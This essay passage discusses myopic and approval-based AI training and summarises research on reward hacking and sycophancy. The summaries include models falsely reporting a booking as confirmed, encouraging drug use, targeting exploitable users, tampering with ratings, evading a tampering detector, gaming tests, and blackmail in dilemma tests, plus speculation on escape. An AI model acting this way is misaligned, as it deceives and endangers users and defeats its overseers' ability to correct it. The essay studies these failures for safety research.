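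Von Osten gave Hans a carrot when the horse tapped the right number. His judgement of each answer was sound, but Hans still learned to respond to his cues rather than work out the answer. This only became apparent when the person judging didn't know the answer, which is also the situation in which people would most like to rely on a capable AI system.

Von Osten's own checks didn't help either. He believed that Hans could hear questions spoken silently in the mind, and he tested this by covering the horse's ears or his own nose and mouth. Hans failed 19 of the 20 tests in which he supposedly couldn't hear, and passed all 28 in which he could. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans got some answers right even when he supposedly couldn't hear the questions. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's expectations had misled him. An overseer who checks a learner with the same judgement she used to train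 it may also get the result she expects.

### Dogs that found what was not there

Detection dogs commonly train with someone present who knows where the scent is, so they could learn to follow that person's cues, as Hans did. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer tested 18 teams of dogs and handlers trained to find drugs, explosives or both. The tests took place in a church that neither the dogs nor the handlers had visited before (UC Davis, 2011).

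Each team searched four rooms twice. The researchers told the handlers that a room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked a scent in two of the rooms. But none of the rooms contained drugs or explosives. One room had only red paper, one had only decoys (sausage and tennis balls), one had red paper at a decoy, and one had neither.

Every alert was therefore wrong, and the handlers reported 225 of them in 144 searches. Teams more often finished a room without a false alert when it had no red paper. In the rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper influenced the location of alerts more than the decoys did. The average number of alerts didn't differ between the four kinds of room, so the handlers' beliefs seem to have affected the location of alerts more than their number.

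These results could mean that the dogs, like Hans, responded to their handlers, who slowed down or stared at the paper. They could also mean that handlers saw an alert where the dog had done nothing special. An observer recorded what the handlers reported, but DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) point out in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* that nobody directly observed what the dogs did.

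DeChant and colleagues ran a follow-up with 20 professional and 39 sport teams. Each team searched two areas containing a scent and one that was empty. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two scents and one empty area. Dogs in the sport teams looked back at their handlers more often when the handlers hadn't been told, but false alerts were about equally common either way. In the empty area, 40% of professional teams and 51% of sport teams gave at least one false alert.

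This is weaker evidence against Lit's result than it looks. Handlers who knew about the empty area reported expecting to find a scent there about as strongly as those who didn't know, so the information may not have changed what they believed. Unlike the red paper in Lit's study, it also gave no one a particular spot to suspect. NPR reported that trainers denounced Lit's study and that she couldn't get their cooperation for more research.

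### Training on what people like

A question often shows a language model which answer the person would like, even though the model can't see the person's body language. Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the chatbot to raise the predicted score.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes answers better or only more persuasive. The models either answered questions about long passages, arguing for each answer, or wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. They approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, but correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering experiments,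 the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models fabricated more believable evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried.

These numbers are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to hack. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

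Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had helped produce some of the evidence for that incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to mark the model down for mentioning it, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another task, users asked for support in doing something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when they got it, so the model learned to encourage them.

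The model learned to encourage drug use in therapy-style conversations and to agree with extreme opinions in a set of political questions. Each task involved a single reply, which was the rewarded action, so a shorter horizon couldn't have prevented this. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. These didn't significantly increase the harmful behaviour, though they suspect their training method was too unstable for the model to learn to use the extra steps.

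The model also learned to single people out. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, it recognised them from their descriptions and treated everyone else properly. To see why such a small group is enough, take a simplified case in which these users approve only of encouragement and all others approve only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns an average reward of 0.98, and switching to encouragement for the 2% raises it to 1.00. The average gain is tiny, but training adjusts the model's reply to each user by the reward at stake in that conversation, and with one of the 2%, encouragement earns 1 instead of 0.

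Williams and colleagues had trouble stopping this. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapy task, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

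The researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable ratings, so the experiment shows what training can do with such ratings but not how common they are. It also suggests keeping the overseer's identity from the model as a precaution when using approval reward. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the particular paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. An assistant rated by its own user has much more information about its rater.

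A related problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The episode therefore doesn't show the effect of the ratings alone.

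### How much flattery comes from approval?

Measurements in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggest that flattery often doesn't begin with approval. The paper tested three open models after each stage of training: learning to predict text, copying examples of good answers, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It measured how often the models gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice.

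Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came after preference training. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose from 81.8% to 93.5% between preference training and the final version, which had also undergone reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Rewarding checkable answers is closer to rewarding outcomes than to rewarding approved actions.

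Studies differ on how often untuned models give in to pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models got a bare challenge to a correct answer. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely gave in, but models that had gone through later training did. In Yang and colleagues' test, even untuned models often gave in, which may be because the test used stronger pressure, including made-up citations. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreeing with the user was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites a formal proof that optimizing against a learned reward can amplify such a bias.

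These findings are compatible if the amount of optimization matters. The preference training that Yang and colleagues studied used pairs of answers, whereas Williams and colleagues repeatedly collected new ratings of the latest model and trained on them, so any trick that had begun to work could become more common in the next round. MONA would also optimize approval by reinforcement learning. And if a model already flatters people fairly often, training can reinforce the flattery without the model first having to discover it by chance.

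### Grading the reasoning

An overseer who checks each step of an argument leaves less room for a persuasive wrong answer. Early results were good. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that rewarding final answers and rewarding steps led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but that sound reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model imitating it. Their best methods cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used graders to pick the best of many solutions to competition problems. A grader trained on steps picked a right solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

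Lightman and colleagues used their grader only to choose among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never trained against the grader, so it could not learn the grader's weaknesses. Training against a step grader is harder. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists step graders among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because a learned grader led to reward hacking. Such a grader is itself a model with fixed blind spots, and a learner that writes millions of steps will find some of them. Penalizing bad reasoning may also hide it without removing it.

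### Asking about a different action

A learner can get undeserved approval by misleading the overseer or by interfering with the rating itself, for instance by changing the file that stores it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove the reward for interfering with the rating.

Normally, an agent takes an action and the overseer rates that action. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the overseer to rate the other, $k$. Training then uses only the rating of $k$:

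$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s), \qquad \tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c$$

Here $\delta(s,k)$ is the overseer's honest approval of $k$, and $c$ is whatever the action taken, $a$, has added to the rating. Because the agent chose $a$ and $k$ independently, $c$ is the same on average whichever action the overseer is rating, so it doesn't make any action look better than another.

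Suppose an agent can work, which earns an approval of 1, or tamper, which earns 0 but adds 10 to the next recorded rating. It currently does each half the time.

| What training compares | Work | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Rating when the overseer rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Average rating when she rates a separate action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, both actions gain an average of 5 from tampering that happens half the time, so work stays ahead by 1. The overseer doesn't have to notice the tampering or know that it is possible.

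Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The approval came from a network trained with secure rewards, and the agents trained on it had a horizon of one step. Each approval method had two versions, which used different learning algorithms.

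| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, long horizon | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |

An agent whose rewards couldn't be altered scored 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the better version of decoupled approval disturbed them about as rarely as one could expect. The myopically trained agents in the middle row didn't go looking for the blocks, but they moved them when they came across them on the way to an apple. The short horizon removed the reward for creating opportunities to tamper, but the agents were still rewarded for tampering when an opportunity arose. Decoupling removed most of that remaining reward.

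Penalizing tampering worked much worse. The researchers trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. When they used it to penalize an agent during training, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and avoided detection in 46% of all episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic and fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings in particular. They also assume that the overseer's approval is accurate to begin with.

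That second assumption rules out most language model cases. If an assistant proposes the false message "your booking is confirmed", a user who can't tell it's false will rate it highly whether or not the assistant sends it. Similarly, an overseer has to read a persuasive argument to rate it, so the argument can persuade her even if the agent never uses it. Decoupling only protects the rating from the effects of the agent's actions, not from the content the overseer is judging. It also makes her work harder, since she has to judge actions that nobody carries out. If she rates each proposal before the agent acts on it, as MONA allows, the action can't alter its own rating anyway, so decoupling adds little.

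### Are these failures milder?

Supporters of rewarding approved actions mostly accept that learners will exploit the approver, but consider this a less serious problem. Shah argued that small errors in approval are unlikely to make a disastrous plan the highest-rated one. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar argument about process-based supervision, which Byrnes discusses in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. Karnofsky accepts that training will reward proposals that look better than they are, but says this isn't the kind of habit that leads to AI systems escaping human control.

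Byrnes tentatively agrees. He expects the explanations attached to proposals to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and then false where the auditor can't check them. He still thinks this is much less bad than a system that manipulates its auditors into helping it escape, because a learner whose only goal is a high score for today's proposal would gain nothing from escaping next month.

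Harm can still be serious even if it is less bad than losing control. The model encouraged simulated therapy users to take drugs, and it didn't need a long plan to do so. Yang and colleagues mention real cases, including a teenager's suicide, that people have linked to sycophantic chatbots and that led to lawsuits against OpenAI. An overseer who approves a dangerous design because its explanation is convincing could also cause damage that no later rating can undo.

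Whether these failures are easier to catch depends on the check. All the evidence of a single-step hack is in one action, so a second reviewer with more time can examine it without having to connect harmless-looking submissions from different days. Letting raters see results before rating, as in the shopping experiment, also exposes some false claims, but it can bring back multi-step hacks.

But the usual checks often missed the problem. Williams and colleagues' harmful models frequently scored no worse than the original on sycophancy and toxicity tests, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of therapy users were exploitable. Another model could recognise open encouragement of drug use, but it was less reliable at detecting subtler behaviour, such as talking a user out of a booking. Clever Hans convinced a commission and his own teacher, but he failed when the questioner didn't know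 the answer. Developers can test a language model in a similar way by hiding the rater's beliefs from it, or by using questions that seem open to the rater but that someone else has answered. The second test is possible only for tasks where such answers exist.

Byrnes also worries that if the model thinks for a long time before each proposal, training will reward it for working out how the auditor will react to different wordings. He calls this a specific and fairly benign kind of manipulation, but suspects the skill could carry over to other kinds. A model that is good at predicting its auditor could use that ability for a longer plan, if it ever had one.

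## Does short-sighted training produce a learner that ignores distant outcomes?

A model that predicts its auditor well can use that skill in a long-term plan only if it has a long-term aim. Myopic training never rewards the model for reaching such an aim, and developers hope this will produce myopic cognition, in which the model neither plans for later results nor gives them any weight.

A mind that ignored distant outcomes would be very strange. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines an employee who believes that the world will end as soon as she sends an email. Her boss will then read the email at the gates of heaven, decide whether sending it would have been right for the project, and send her to heaven or hell. The world doesn't end, but she believes the same thing about her next email. She cares how the recipient would respond only because her boss may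 have an opinion about it. Real employees are different because even lazy ones know that a performance review is coming.

### Planning to be approved

Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training doesn't specifically favor learners that ignore distant outcomes. He compared an agent trained ordinarily on a reward with an agent trained one step at a time on approval, where the approval for each action equals the most reward that could be collected after it. Both agents do well if they can work out which actions lead to high reward later, because the second agent's approval depends on that too.

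Suppose an overseer rates each turn in a maze at $0.9^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps left to the exit after the turn. A left turn that leaves 6 steps earns 0.53, and a right turn that leaves 9 earns 0.39. The learner can memorise the approved turns if the maze is always the same, but if every maze is new, it has to look ahead to the exit to predict which turn the overseer will rate higher, even if it is trained to maximise only the next rating.

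This learner plans, but it doesn't necessarily care about getting out. It may look for the exit only to find out what the overseer will like. We could test this by giving the overseer a faulty map and letting the learner see both the map and the real exit. A learner that wants approval would follow the map, and one that wants to get out would not. (Outcome devaluation uses the same trick of separating two things that normally go together.)

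Shah agreed that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking, and he thought it wasn't particularly likely to do so in a generally intelligent system. He still valued the method because small errors in approval are unlikely to reward a catastrophe. For example, a person rating each action wouldn't have approved of the racing boat driving in circles. Shah specified that he was talking about what the feedback rewards, not the goals the learner ends up with.

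Another participant in the debate added that a myopically trained agent would become dangerous only if many separate judgements of single actions happened to add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the judgements aren't really separate, because the overseer bases all of them on where she thinks the actions will lead. He imagined a model that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda sways her to rate the paragraph slightly higher. The model then earns a reward for a plan to manipulate her, even though the horizon was a single paragraph.

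This can happen only if she predicts the book in enough detail for it to persuade her. Ngo thought a less detailed prediction would usually also be too rough for judging skilled work. She could instead ask whether the paragraph would help her if she had to finish the novel herself, which would give her no reason to imagine the model's propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues list six kinds of approval, and this is the safest of them.

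Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher in the debate, cared more about myopic cognition than myopic training. He favoured scoring a model by how closely its output matches what the overseer would have produced, so that she never has to judge the effects of the model's actions. But if the overseer is pursuing a goal, a model could get the same score either by working out what she would do or by pursuing that goal itself.

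### What a model learns while it thinks

Byrnes has a more detailed argument for why long-term aims might appear. It concerns Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, in which a model might think for five hours in a sealed environment before it proposes an action. The auditor judges the proposal and may know nothing about the thinking behind it. Byrnes argues as follows:

1. The model makes better proposals if it sets itself subgoals while thinking, for instance by noticing that a line of thought looks productive and pursuing it.
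2. It also does better if it invents new strategies for solving problems. These needn't resemble human ones, because only the final proposal has to make sense to the auditor.
3. It scores higher if it works out how the auditor would react to different proposals, and if it knows what it is confused about.
4. Predicting the auditor involves predicting the future, since her beliefs about what a proposal will lead to have something to do with what it would really lead to.
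5. The model's expectations about the future therefore correlate with its reward, so it will probably come to want some futures more than others.

A model like this could use one of its proposals as the first step of a long plan that nobody ever rewarded.

One objection is that training would weaken any long-term desire that reduced the model's immediate reward. Byrnes accepts this but points out that training strengthens the desire as long as the futures the model wants coincide with good audits. If they coincide on 999 tasks out of 1,000, training can correct the desire on only the one remaining task. That task might also be an opportunity unlike anything in training, such as a chance to escape, and a capable enough system could succeed on its first attempt, before training could correct it.

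The argument applies only if the model does a lot of thinking within each step. Byrnes doesn't know how much is enough. He would worry more about an hour of thought with a large scratchpad than about a single pass through GPT-4, the computation that produces one token. If each step allowed very little hidden thinking, he would stop worrying about long plans, but he would also doubt that the model could do much useful work.

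The first three steps are the most convincing, because they describe skills that a model needs to answer hard questions well. The fifth is much less certain. A weather forecaster paid for accuracy thinks about storms all day without coming to want them. The comparison is imperfect, because the forecaster earns as much for correctly predicting a storm as for sunshine, whereas the model is rewarded for proposals that the auditor expects to turn out well. But even if something correlates with reward, the model may not adopt it as a goal, and Byrnes gives no experiment that tests this.

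Karnofsky accepts that a model could develop unintended goals in this way, but considers it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from a system rewarded for pursuing unintended outcomes. Outcome-based training rewards small deceptions that succeed, so the system can become bolder over time. Under myopic approval, a long-term aim would have to arise as a by-product of training.

Karnofsky also suggests that rewarding approval may reduce the harm if a learner picks up a stand-in for the intended goal. Byrnes replies that this may be true, but would only mean that rewarding outcomes is even worse. The two positions are largely compatible, because Karnofsky is comparing the two methods and Byrnes is asking whether rewarding approval is safe.

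Byrnes and Karnofsky also differ about where the safety would come from. Byrnes would mostly share Karnofsky's optimism about a system that learned almost entirely by imitating human text, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. He thinks such a system would plan mainly in the ways and for the ends that people typically do, which don't include a coup against humanity. But the safety would then come from the imitation, and using reward to train long private thinking would tend to undermine it.

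### Long-range behaviour without a long-range learner

Developers can also bring distant results back in by the way they choose among models. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a game in which an agent repeatedly decides whether to cooperate with or defect from its own past self. Its reward depends on its last two choices:

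| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent 0.5 in the current round but costs it 1 in the next. An agent that cooperates with probability $p$ in every round has an average reward of

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)$$

Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. A learner with a discount factor of zero should still defect, because it ignores the next round. In this game, cooperation stands for any behaviour that gives up reward now to improve the learner's later circumstances.

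Each learner had a single number that determined how often it defected. Trained alone with a discount factor of zero, the learners almost always learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, a common method that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Large populations trained this way often learned to cooperate, and more often when the intervals were short.

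This can happen because learners that cooperate more earn higher average rewards. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time earns −0.05 per round, while one that cooperates 10% of the time earns −0.45. Each training update pushes both toward defecting, but the selection step keeps copying the first and discarding the second.

Selection sometimes produced cooperation even when the interval was a single round, no longer than the learners' own time horizon. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so is now receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

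A similar confusion can arise without any selection. Another learner, which stored one value for each action and also had a discount factor of zero, kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It couldn't see what it had done in the previous round, and it often repeated that action, so defecting could look no better than cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues partly remedied the problem by rotating the learners through separate copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of learners trained alone, though it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

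The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing users an article changes what they like and whether they come back. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. It could score well partly by making its users easier to predict.

These learners each consisted of one number, so they couldn't plan for the future or care about it. They still behaved as if they were investing in later rounds, because the selection process favoured those that did. A learner that doesn't think ahead can therefore still behave in ways that serve a distant result.

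Selecting agents by their outcomes could cause a similar problem with MONA. Suppose a roofing firm pays its crews for each stage that a surveyor approves, but every year replaces the crews whose customers reported damp ceilings. After some years, it may employ more crews that paint over damp ceilings, although it never paid any crew to do so. An AI developer who trains several agents on approval and keeps the one with the best business results is also selecting on outcomes. Choosing once among ten models is a much weaker form of selection than the repeated selection in the experiment, but a developer who wants the protection of a short horizon has to consider the whole process that produces the final model.

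### How far do trained habits spread?

Rewarding one kind of action can change a model's behavior in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the open language model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. They then tested whether it would do things like blackmail someone to block a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

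Misconduct on these tests rose as the model learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. In other runs, the model read in its training prompt that hacking was acceptable. Those models learned the same hacks, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't learned to hack. So a reward's effect on a model's wider behaviour depends on both the rewarded action and how training presents it. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks, and they report that another team found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

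The hacks in this experiment fit into a single submission, so a shorter horizon wouldn't have prevented them. An overseer who read the code and rejected it might have prevented them, and possibly also the misconduct that came with them.

We would like good behaviour to spread in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant had behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

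Choosing the examples by their preference model scores worked even worse. Anthropic uses this model to judge answers in ordinary training, but Kutasov and colleagues think its scores were an uncertain guide to how an assistant should behave in such situations. This is a problem for approval reward because an overseer's judgement may be least reliable in the cases that matter most.

Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Examples in which Claude gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times larger. The model trained on these advice examples also did best on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the misbehaviour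 rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

The results agree with the perfect-labels experiment, in which a model trained on honest programs learned to cheat because of the reasoning that preceded them. They suggest that an overseer who approves only actions may produce good behaviour that doesn't extend far beyond the cases she has judged. However, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model to copy chosen answers in most of their experiments, and they never compared a long horizon with a short one. They also don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack.

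Other fixes have generalized better to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents could measure each problem with existing benchmarks while they worked, and nobody has a comparable benchmark for whether a model has hidden goals beyond its next reward.

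Asking a model whether it cares only about its next rating isn't enough to establish that it does, because its answer could be misleading. Jose and Stastny also trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. If it had really absorbed this view, learning to hack should have done little damage to the rest of its behaviour, as happened when the prompt permitted hacking. But its misconduct scores after hacking ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents.

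A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more work into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Developers would probably need such methods to check for myopic cognition too.

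### Why approval works differently in people

People carry out very long plans with the help of immediate approval. Byrnes gives the example of an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor 15 years later. She has never been a doctor, so no past reward for being one can have taught her to take the class. Byrnes thinks her motivation is almost always the pride she feels now in doing something that people she admires would approve of. Someone who is saving for a car can likewise enjoy telling friends about the plan, or just imagining their reaction.

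People don't usually pursue their goals as ruthlessly as a pure planner would, with sociopaths as the main exception. Byrnes attributes much of this to an inborn part of the brain's reward system. In his account, it makes us feel good when a person who is paying attention to us is pleased, and bad when that person is unhappy. The feeling then extends to absent people whose reactions we only imagine, so most people take pride in following social norms even when nobody is watching.

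An immediate reward can support a person's plan that lasts for years, and it can also restrain how they carry it out. Byrnes doubts that this would transfer to AI systems trained on approval. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices a robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it following the rules, and to be willing to deceive her to get that.

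In Byrnes's account, the brain's own reward system can respond to a person's thoughts, so a person can feel ashamed of a motive that nobody else knows about. By contrast, an overseer who sees only a model's proposal has to give it the same rating whether the motive behind it is good or bad.

Language models may have picked up some of the human pattern by imitating people, and they often behave as if they had. Researchers disagree about whether this is robust. Byrnes takes no side, because he expects the most powerful AI systems to be built differently. If they learn mainly by reinforcement, he thinks they will have nothing like human pride or shame unless their designers deliberately build it in. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and Byrnes has strong concerns that it wouldn't work even if they did. An AI system wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people whose approval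 it needed.
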